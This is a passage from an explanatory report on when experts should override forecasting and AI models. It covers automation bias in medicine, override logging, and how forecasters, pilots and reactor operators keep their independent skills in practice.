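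An office has to estimate the weight from past forecasts, and the estimate is often poor. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that Bates and Granger's optimal weights perform badly on real data and that simple combinations repeatedly beat sophisticated ones. With 30 past forecasts and a measured correlation of 0.4, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.66. For the expert in the table, the best weight could be anywhere from 30% down to almost zero.

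A plain average is a risky default when the expert is much less accurate than the model. In this example, the average is more accurate than the model only if the correlation is below 0.25. It is safer to give the expert a small fixed weight. With a weight of 20%, the error spread is 1.82 at a correlation of 0.2 and 2.02 at 0.6, so the office gets most of the benefit if the expert is independent and loses very little accuracy otherwise.

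The formula applies to a forecast that the expert made independently. An expert who has seen the model's forecast and moved partway toward it has already partly averaged the two. If the office then averages the result with the model's forecast again, it will give the expert too little weight.

### Which adjustments improved sales forecasts

Companies have much more data on adjustments than most forecast offices do, because they predict sales of hundreds of products every week or month. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where planners could change forecasts made by software. The changes improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate. Lowering a forecast was much more likely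 to improve it than raising it.

An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives figures for three manufacturers and a retailer. In the table, "small" and "large" adjustments are those below and above the median size.

| | Median error before | Median error after | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction |
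|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

When the retailer's planners raised forecasts, they doubled the median error. About half of these changes were in the wrong direction and another third went too far. The manufacturers' planners did better on the median, but a few of their increases were so excessive that they raised the average error of these forecasts from 29.1% to 39.6%. Wishful thinking is one likely cause, since someone planning a promotion wants it to succeed.

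Larger adjustments probably worked better because planners made them when they had solid information, such as a confirmed promotion, and made small ones on a hunch. Rather than telling experts to adjust more boldly, it therefore makes more sense to ask for a reason before any adjustment and to leave the forecast alone if the only reason is that the number looks slightly wrong.

These planners had two advantages that an expert working with a modern forecasting model may lack. First, their software was weak, and the retailer's was less accurate than assuming that sales would stay the same as in the previous period. Second, the software used only simple statistical methods based on past sales, so planners could be fairly sure that it hadn't allowed for next month's promotion.

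With an opaque model, forecasters have a much harder time knowing whether the model has already accounted for a piece of information. A forecaster might raise a storm's predicted strength because the sea ahead is unusually warm, and so count the warm water twice if the model already included it. A list of the model's inputs helps to rule out some of these mistakes, but it doesn't show how much an input influenced a particular forecast.

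### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. This falls short of what an institution usually hopes for when it lets experts overrule a model, which is that the two together will be more accurate than either alone.

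Whether combining people and AI helped depended heavily on which performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. In one of the experiments, an AI system was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and people were 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. When the task in that experiment was identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate and together they reached 90%.

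Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an expert who loses skill would make worse forecasts and also be worse at judging when to overrule the model.

The comparison with the better of the two is a little harsh, since an institution may not know in advance which will be better, as the hurricane centre did not in 2025. But it is fair once a long record shows that the model is ahead.

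More capable AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People again did better with AI than alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this might reflect other differences between the experiments. The researchers audited only small samples of the agents' work.

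Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when a person and an AI are more accurate together than either is alone. Suppose an AI is more accurate than a doctor at a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the doctor never abandons an answer on which both agree. Compared with the AI alone, the pair gains a correct answer each time the doctor rightly overrules the AI and loses one each time the doctor wrongly does so. The pair is therefore more accurate than the AI only if the doctor's overrides are right more often than wrong.

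They applied this to seven medical datasets in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (often simulated), and then made a final decision. The table's last column, calculated from their published counts, covers cases where doctors kept their first diagnosis when the AI disagreed.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
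| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

In the four tasks where the AI was more accurate than the doctors, the doctors' overrides were wrong more often than right, and the final decisions were less accurate than the AI's. In the three tasks where the doctors were slightly more accurate, the final decisions were more accurate than either alone.

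Campagner and colleagues call the first pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI may discourage people from correcting it, but their counts show that doctors overruled the AI too readily. In the knee study, radiologists wrongly kept their own answer 238 times and wrongly switched to the AI's only 21 times. The other three tasks where the AI outperformed the doctors show the same imbalance. The doctors may have been reluctant to give up an answer they had already committed to.

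### Good reasons to depart from the model

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the prediction. The difficulty, as Campagner and colleagues put it, is to identify "broken leg" cases more often than one invents them.

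Experts should follow the model by default when it has a better record than they do in similar situations and they have no relevant information that it lacks. An expert who feels that the forecast is wrong has good reason to recheck the inputs, but these results suggest that the expert should not change the forecast on that feeling alone unless their past hunches have been right.

Adjustment makes sense when a model has a known fault of roughly known size. If a learned model's peak winds have been 10% too low in similar storms, a forecaster can raise them to compensate and leave the track alone. An office can often automate such a correction and probably should, because people apply corrections inconsistently and may keep applying one after a model update has fixed the fault.

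Overruling makes sense when the forecast is based on false information or the model has no track record in situations like the current one. If the model's starting position for a storm is 60 miles from where an aircraft has just found the centre, the forecaster has little reason to stay close to the model's track. Even then, the forecaster needs a better forecast to issue, such as one from another model that started from the right position.

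How often an override has to be right depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as recalling a healthy patient for more tests, a doctor who overrules the AI to recall someone needs to be right only about 1 time in 11, while a doctor who overrules it to send someone home needs to be right more than 10 times out of 11.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

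Experts who see the model's answer before forming their own can defer to it too readily. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the early experiments and found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Complacency appeared mainly when several tasks competed for people's attention, and simple practice did not overcome it.

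*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
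|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment cannot show how many of these errors they would have made without a suggestion, because they had one for every mammogram. As Sánchez points out, the system was also simulated, so the figures do not apply directly to a real product.

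In a British study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammogram cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI aid. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the aid got wrong. For cancers that the aid missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. In these cases, readers also fixed their eyes on fewer points per second with the aid.

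False alarms from the aid did not have the same effect. On healthy cases that it wrongly flagged, readers gave the all-clear more often with the aid than without it (39% versus 21%). A reader can examine a flagged area and dismiss it, but nothing prompts a second look at a cancer that the aid has missed. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because the cases were tricky and everyone read them unaided first. Median reading time also rose with the number of flags, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

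Inexperienced readers may be less able to dismiss false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. The share did not change among very experienced readers. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings. If experience protects people from wrong advice, an institution whose newcomers never become skilled will be more vulnerable as its senior staff retire.

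Doctors who have learned about AI's weaknesses can still follow its mistakes. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Those given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than the others. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, but because every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped.

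Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training saw ChatGPT's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the system's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, based on the judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings were in effect second opinions from other models, so the extra information may explain the improvement better than any change in attitude.

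### Political and economic questions

Forecasters who estimate the chance of events such as an election result or a rise in inflation have fewer physical laws to check a forecast against. An AI assistant can give them both a probability and an argument for it.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people recruited online to answer six questions about future events with help from a language model. One group's assistant followed the principles of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A second group's assistant was instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. A control group used a weaker model that offered no predictions. Both groups with the stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group.

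Surprisingly, the deliberately bad assistant helped almost as much as the good one, though one unusual question strongly affected the results. Without that question, the improvements were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the bad one. The comparison shows that the stronger assistants helped ordinary people, but it does not show that people with an assistant beat the assistant alone, or that experienced forecasters would benefit as much.

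Later evidence from trials of assistants is thin. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that Schoenegger and colleagues' study does not establish why people improved. It also cites a preliminary pilot in which certain collaborative traits were associated with better joint forecasts. It argues that studies should compare results with those of both ordinary crowds and superforecasters.

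Assistance can help every individual and still make a crowd's average forecast worse. If n people have the same error spread s, and every pair's errors have a correlation of r, the squared error spread of their average is

s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

Suppose 50 analysts make forecasts whose errors each have a spread of 3 and a correlation of 0.1 with one another. The error of their average forecast has a spread of about 1.03. An assistant reduces each analyst's spread to 2.5 but raises the correlation to 0.5, because everyone has read similar advice. Every analyst is more accurate, but the spread of the average forecast's error has risen to about 1.79.

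It is unclear whether AI assistants make a crowd's forecasts worse in practice. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that their assistants did, but *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites work in which AI advice made individuals more accurate while damaging the wisdom of the crowd. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a reason to expect such harm, which is that many people may privately consult the same authoritative source. An agency can guard against this by collecting analysts' estimates before they consult the assistant, then counting the assistant's forecast once in the average.

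As with weather models, using several AI systems helps only if they make different errors. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of language models on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Many leading models made highly correlated predictions, but Grok 4's were less like the others', so it contributed more than its share to the best combinations. The same reasoning favours keeping an analyst who is less accurate than the AI but makes different mistakes.

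AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that AI systems improved steadily in Metaculus tournaments in 2024 and 2025 but remained behind the platform's elite forecasters. By June 2026, Aitchison and colleagues described the top systems as approaching superforecasters' accuracy. The underlying language models have improved since, so the gap may have closed by December. Most analysts are not superforecasters, so an agency should assume that a top system is more accurate than its typical analyst unless the agency's records show otherwise.

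### Recording overrides and scoring them later

An institution can find out whether its own experts' overrides help by keeping an *override log*. For every forecast, or a random sample if there are too many, the log should contain:

1. the expert's own forecast, made before seeing the model's where time allows (which is also good practice for the expert)
2. the model's forecast and the version of the model
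3. the forecast that the institution issued
4. the reason for any change, including what the expert knew that the model probably did not
5. what happened.

The log must include forecasts that the expert left alone. Otherwise it will show bad overrides but miss cases where the expert dropped a correct judgment to follow the model. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* why simpler measures are inadequate. The rate at which people agree with an AI shows how much they rely on it, but not whether they rely on it at the right times. Trust surveys don't show this either, because people may rely on a system they distrust or trust one that is often wrong.

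The institution scores an override by comparing the error of the issued forecast with the error of the model's forecast. For probabilities, it can use the difference in Brier scores. It should then group the overrides by size and direction, as Fildes and colleagues did with sales forecasts, and by the reason the expert gave. A hurricane office might find that its forecasters improve the model's forecasts of storm strength when they cite aircraft data, but make its track forecasts worse when they cite experience. The institution should separately score changes it made to keep the forecast steady, since these were not meant to reduce the average error.

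Measuring how often overrides are right takes many cases. If 18 of 30 overrides were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a coin toss takes about 190 overrides, so most institutions will have to pool several experts' records. Pooling also makes managers less likely to blame someone for a single bad call. Snellman thought this kind of criticism discouraged forecasters from departing from the guidance.

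A reasonable rule is to let experts keep making a type of override until the log has enough cases to judge it. If these overrides have made forecasts worse, considering how much harm different errors do, the model's forecast should stand in such cases unless a second expert agrees to the change. If they have made forecasts better, the institution should encourage them and consider building the correction into the system. After a major update to the model, the institution should restart the count, because the old overrides corrected a different model's errors.

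Overrides are harder to score in hospitals, because a doctor's decision can change the outcome. If a model predicts that a patient has a low risk of dying, but the doctor disagrees, treats the patient and saves them, a simple score will count the override as a mistake. Hospitals therefore need to score these overrides against something the treatment did not affect, such as a later test result or a blind review of the case by other doctors.

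The expert's first forecasts can also be used to estimate m, h and r. A rising h suggests that the expert's unaided forecasts are getting worse, if the cases have not become harder. A rising r suggests that the expert is making more of the model's mistakes, perhaps from seeing its forecast too early or learning to forecast the way it does.

Keeping a log is not enough if nobody acts on it. Fildes and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which people kept making needless adjustments even though a display showed that the changes reduced their accuracy and cost them money.

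## Keeping experts in practice and training their successors

To keep an override log, experts first make their own forecasts, which is also the easiest way to stay in practice. The more demanding measures are scheduled work with the model off, rehearsal of past cases, and rotation through duties that people still do by hand. Each gives practice in a different part of the job, so most offices will need more than one. None of them seems to have had a long trial with weather forecasters. The best evidence comes from airline pilots, and the most detailed rules come from nuclear power.

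### Forecasting before seeing the guidance

The forecaster studies the observations and writes down a storm's track or strength, or the chance of rain, before opening the model's forecast. This gives practice in making a forecast from raw data, but not in the rest of the job, because the forecaster sees the model's forecast a few minutes later.

The main drawback is the time required, since ten minutes on each of 180 shifts comes to 30 hours a year. Accuracy need not fall, because the forecaster still sees the guidance before issuing anything, and it may improve if the independent first forecast is averaged in. One risk is that forecasters will cling to what they wrote first, as the doctors in Campagner and colleagues' datasets may have done. Giving the first forecast a small fixed weight, instead of leaving the forecaster to argue for it, reduces that risk.

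Some designers of decision aids build the same idea into software and call it *cognitive forcing*. The user has to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared such designs with ordinary explanations of the AI's advice. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the cognitive forcing designs, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The experiment measured decisions made with the AI available, so it does not show whether anyone kept or gained a skill.

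A later study is less encouraging. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news items were real or fake, then discussed each item with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average while they had the chatbot. But when they judged new items alone straight after these sessions, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, even though they had given their own answer before each discussion.

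The fall in accuracy may not be a loss of skill. Participants also judged items at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot, and their accuracy on those did not change significantly. Perhaps they had come to expect the chatbot to give them the answer and tried less hard just after using it. Each person also judged only a few new items at a time, and the chatbot was designed to persuade people rather than teach them.

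Making a forecast before seeing the model's is still worthwhile, because it takes little work and produces a record of unaided forecasts. But forecasters learn little from a careless guess made just to get to the model. Snellman's league table suggests that they try harder when their forecasts are scored, so the office should score the first forecasts as well as the issued ones.

### Working with the model off

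On a model-off shift, the forecaster does the whole job without the model. They practise working at speed, coordinating with other offices and committing to a forecast with no other number to compare it with. The office has to decide what to switch off. If it hides only one learned model, the forecaster rehearses for the failure of one provider but still has plenty of other guidance. Hiding all the guidance is a much harder test of the forecaster's own judgement.

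Issuing some forecasts without the model can seem to reduce accuracy only slightly on average. In the earlier example, the model had an error spread of 2 and the expert a spread of 3, and the office achieved about 1.82 by giving the expert a 20% weight. If one forecast in 20 came from the expert alone, the overall spread would rise only to about 1.90. But on those shifts the public would get a forecast with a spread of 3, which is hard to defend when a storm is near. If the office can spare the extra staff time, a colleague can instead issue the official forecast with the model while the expert logs an unaided one, so the public forecast loses no accuracy.

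The colonoscopy studies leave it unclear whether alternating between aided and unaided work is enough to keep people sharp.

Airlines have faced this problem for much longer. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, responded to an increase in manual handling errors by encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) recommends, but does not require, manual flying in training and on ordinary flights, for example when the workload is low.

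Three years later, auditors reported in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2016) that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew manually and did not know whether its advice had changed anything. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One airline restricted manual flying to "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

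Asking the pilots would not have filled this gap. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots' average scores for manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standards. A forecast office should therefore record unaided shifts as they happen, rather than rely on what forecasters remember or believe about their own practice.

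The FAA gave more specific guidance in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), which encourages pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically and lets the captain decide when conditions are suitable. It also tells airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for them. A quota can push people to practise at a bad time, but without one, people on a busy roster can easily put practice off for a year.

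US law does set one minimum. According to the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Pilot qualification*, nobody may serve as a required pilot on an airline flight without having made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type of aeroplane within the preceding 90 days. Those made in an approved simulator count. A pilot who falls short must make three more under supervision, including:

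- a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine
- a landing from an instrument approach, down to the lowest minimum that the airline has authority to use
- a landing to a full stop.

The rule requires pilots to have recently taken off and landed but does not mention the autopilot, so they can meet it without having recently flown by hand for any length of time.

### Recent practice and manual skill

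Simulator studies suggest that recent practice matters more than long experience. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots. They had to fly an instrument approach in a crosswind with one working engine and no autopilot, then climb away because cloud hid the runway. Examiners rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but weak.

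The average pilot in Ebbatson's study had flown only three manual approaches in the previous month. Pilots who had flown more kept a steadier airspeed. The correlation between recent manual approaches and variation in speed was −0.44 after controlling for total flying hours. Total hours did not correlate significantly with any aspect of performance.

A correlation of that size accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how steadily pilots held their speed. Practice may not be the cause, because pilots have some choice about when to switch off the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may switch it off more often. Ebbatson also tested dozens of measures, so a few of the correlations probably arose by chance.

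Comparing long-haul with short-haul pilots partly avoids the problem of choice, because the schedule largely determines how often they land. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared two very different groups:

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots tested | 27 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
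| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Exceeded the licensing limits on a manual approach | 7 | 2 |

The captains flew less accurately despite having more than four times the experience. But they were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so the groups differed in more than practice.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, including captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul pilots, and fleet was the strongest predictor of precision. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The random selection helps because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer for such a test. Differences between long-haul and short-haul aircraft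 could still explain some of the gap.

The 2014 figures also suggest that a legal minimum can be far too low to preserve a skill. The captains, who flew for a European airline, made 3.4 landings a month, or about ten in 90 days, which is more than three times the US requirement. A quarter of them still exceeded the limits when they had to fly the approach by hand. Counting a forecaster's shifts would have the same weakness if the forecaster spent most of them following a model.

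These studies mainly measured how precisely pilots handled an aircraft. Judgement probably needs more frequent practice than hand-eye skill, according to older research summarised in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. A forecast office should therefore prefer short sessions throughout the year to a single annual course.

### Rehearsing past cases

In a rehearsal, the forecaster works through a real storm using only the data available at the time, then immediately finds out what happened. This gives practice in recognizing rare and dangerous weather, which a model-off shift on a quiet day cannot provide. A rehearsal can cover a five-day storm in an afternoon, without putting the public forecast at risk. Rehearsals do take staff time, and choosing and preparing the cases is considerable work.

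Nuclear plants depend on rehearsal, because nobody wants operators to practise a coolant leak on a working reactor. The part of the Code of Federal Regulations headed *Licenses* combines ordinary shifts, drills and tests for operators of US power reactors:

- **Shifts.** To keep active status, an operator must do the job on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter.
- **Return after a lapse.** An operator who falls short must complete at least 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming the job.
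- **Tests.** Operators must pass an operating test every year. They must also pass a comprehensive written examination as part of a retraining programme that lasts no more than two years and then starts again.
- **Drills.** Where the plant's design makes them relevant, operators must practise 12 kinds of operation and emergency every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They practise others, such as control rods that will not move, every two years. A simulator can stand in for anything that they do not do at the plant.

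The quarterly shifts come to 56 or 60 hours. They keep operators familiar with the plant, but most are uneventful, so the rules also require drills. Operators who perform clearly badly in the tests, or while a supervisor is observing them, go into accelerated retraining. A weather service could copy this combination of regular work, drills for rare emergencies and tests that have consequences. The rules show what a cautious regulator considers prudent, but they are not evidence that seven shifts are enough or that six would be too few.

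Medicine provides some evidence that rehearsal works. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review in which simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. They caution that an institution still has to check for each task whether designed exercises cover the same range of cases as routine work.

Predictable rehearsals may be of little use. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General describes a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced emergencies both in the scripted form common in airline training and in less predictable conditions. Their training did not seem to carry over well to the less predictable emergencies. A forecast office should therefore not tell forecasters in advance what kind of case they will face. Some sessions should include a model forecast that turned out badly wrong, and others one that was right,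 so that forecasters don't learn to distrust every model forecast they see in training.

### Rotating through manual duties

Rotation moves forecasters for a week or more into duties that people still do by hand, such as locating storm centres from satellite pictures. Forecasters practise these duties in full, under real deadlines, and see weather they would not see at their usual desk.

It is also the most disruptive of the four measures. Someone has to cover the forecaster's usual post, and a person returning to a duty that has become unfamiliar will be slower and less accurate at first. For comparison, the 40 supervised hours for a lapsed reactor operator take up one person's working week and part of a colleague's attention.

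*Flying the Needles* recommends something similar for long-haul crews, either flying on both short-haul and long-haul fleets or moving between them more often. The study supports the idea indirectly, because short-haul pilots flew better by hand, but it did not test whether long-haul pilots improve when they move to short-haul flying. An office that adopts rotation can check whether its own staff improve by testing them shortly before and after they rotate.

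Rotating experts through manual duties keeps them in practice only while those duties exist. If a weather service also automates its storm analysis, its forecasters will have to practice on past cases instead.

### Training newcomers

All of these measures maintain skills that people already have. Newcomers have to acquire them first.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) showed that good practice scores can reveal little about learning. Their randomised experiment, described in Tsipursky's *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (2026), involved nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practised with a chatbot that could simply supply answers, some with an AI tutor designed to make them work through the problem, and some without AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had used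 the chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor did not differ significantly from that group, despite their much higher practice scores.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar library of ready-made code. On a quiz afterwards, those who used an AI assistant averaged 50% and those who worked without it averaged 67%. Gan and Gan note that the outcome varied with how people used the assistant. Programmers who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, largely avoided the loss, while those who left the coding or debugging to it did badly. However, only a few people used it in each way, and they chose how to use it, so the more curious programmers may have learned more in any case.

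AI can also help newcomers learn a skill. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during live conversations. With the suggestions, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the system went down, agents who had used it appeared to keep some of the improvement. Tsipursky tentatively suggests that an agent who edits a suggestion and sees how the customer reacts gets useful feedback, while a student who copies an answer misses the practice.

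Forecasters usually find out within days whether a forecast was right. But a track from an opaque model shows a trainee where the storm may go without showing how to work that out, whereas a reply suggested to a support agent is an example of what the agent has to learn to write. Trainees who copy good tracks for a year may learn what they look like and still be unable to draw one from the observations.

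Newcomers can also learn the wrong thing, which *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) calls *mis-skilling*. The paper cites an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw none, and their confidence stopped matching their accuracy. It also mentions a second-year resident who had a "flawless" AI-written note but struggled to explain the reasoning in it.

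Newcomers' basic questions are an easy way for senior staff to discover what newcomers don't know, so senior staff may miss these gaps when newcomers ask AI instead. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, most participants described learning with AI as shallower than learning by reading, research and trial and error. Some followed a rule to guard against this, such as never using a function without understanding the reason for it. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors asked AI how to write something and asked senior colleagues only about project conventions, business rules and overall design.

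### How far these studies apply to experts

These studies were about learning rather than deskilling. A forecaster with 20 years' experience can often tell when a model's forecast is odd, and so may learn from it where a student would only copy it. The 17% drop in the students' exam scores therefore shouldn't be used to predict how much skill a senior forecaster will lose.

The findings are more relevant to experts who are learning something unfamiliar, such as the weather of a new region or how to use a new kind of satellite data. Shen and Tamkin's participants are the most like these experts, because they could already program and were new only to the library.

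The evidence is strong enough to justify starting newcomers with some unaided training. When Airbus developed its training for the A350, it devoted the first simulator session to manual flying, so that pilots learned to control the aircraft before they used its automation. A forecast office could likewise have newcomers work from past cases and live observations for a few weeks, without the model. After that, they would see the model's forecast only once they had made their own and explained it to a senior colleague. If they use a language model as a tutor, it should be set up to give them questions and withhold the forecast. Newcomers will produce less in the meantime, and no trial has shown that this order works best for forecasters.

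### A year's practice for a ten-person office

Suppose that an office has ten forecasters, each of whom works 1,700 hours and 180 forecasting shifts a year. It relies heavily on one opaque model and can still get physics-based guidance. A reasonable first plan might look like this:

| Activity | When | Hours per person | Hours for the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a forecast before opening the guidance (10 minutes) | Every shift | 30 | 300 |
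| Work a full 8-hour shift with all guidance hidden, while a colleague issues the official forecast | Once a quarter | 32 | 320 |
| Work through past cases (3 hours) | Every two months | 18 | 180 |
| Handover and supervision for a week of manual storm analysis | Once a year | 8 | 80 |
| Take an unaided test on 24 past cases | Once a year | 8 | 80 |
| Prepare and score the cases | Through the year | 10 | 100 |
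| Total | | 106 | 1,060 |

This is about 6% of the office's working time, or roughly three-fifths of a full-time post. Dropping the model-off shifts and the rotation would reduce the total to 660 hours, but then nobody would practice working a whole shift without help. A newcomer needs perhaps another 100 hours beyond those in the table to work through past cases in the first year, half of them with a senior colleague.

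For the test, each forecaster gets 20 minutes per case to predict a storm's strength 24 hours ahead from the observations alone. The office draws cases at random from the same large pool each year. Each forecaster gets a different set, which excludes storms they have worked on. The test software should block access to the guidance. One pilot who conducts official evaluations told the US auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" when somebody is grading them.

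Ten forecasters who each make 24 test forecasts a year produce 240 in total. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, 240 forecasts give the office an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about a fifth in its average error from one year to the next. One person's average error would have to nearly double to be detected as reliably, because it is based on only 24 forecasts. The office should therefore use the combined result to set the next year's hours, and the individual results mainly to choose what each person practises. Anyone who scores very poorly should take a second set of cases, and get extra practice if that score is also poor.

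The hours in the table are guesses, so the FAA's objection to quotas without scientific evidence applies to them. Several offices could gather evidence by drawing lots to decide which hold model-off shifts monthly and which quarterly, then comparing their test results after two years.

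## How much independent skill an institution needs, and how it loses it

The practice hours in the ten-person office's plan were guesses, partly because the plan did not say how good the forecasters must be without the model. That depends on what the office has to do during an outage, how fast its forecasters lose skill and how long it takes to train more of them. Gan and Gan connect these quantities in a mathematical model of staff who check work for errors with an automated tool. A forecaster who watches for dangerous storms with an AI model's help is in much the same position.

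### Why a better tool can leave a weaker reserve

The model divides time into periods and makes four main assumptions:

1. The organisation has to catch a certain kind of error. It draws on basic checks that anyone can make, on its staff's skill and on the tool, and the evidence from all three adds up.
2. Skill fades by 15% per period. The organisation can replace it by training people or by leaving them some routine work to do by hand, and both cost money.
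3. The tool sometimes stops working, and everyone knows when it has. Outages take up 20% of the time in the long run and tend to last.
4. The organisation pays for whatever practice and training minimise their cost plus the harm from missed errors. It foresees that skill will fade.

If staff raise false alarms on 5% of sound cases, the share of errors they catch is
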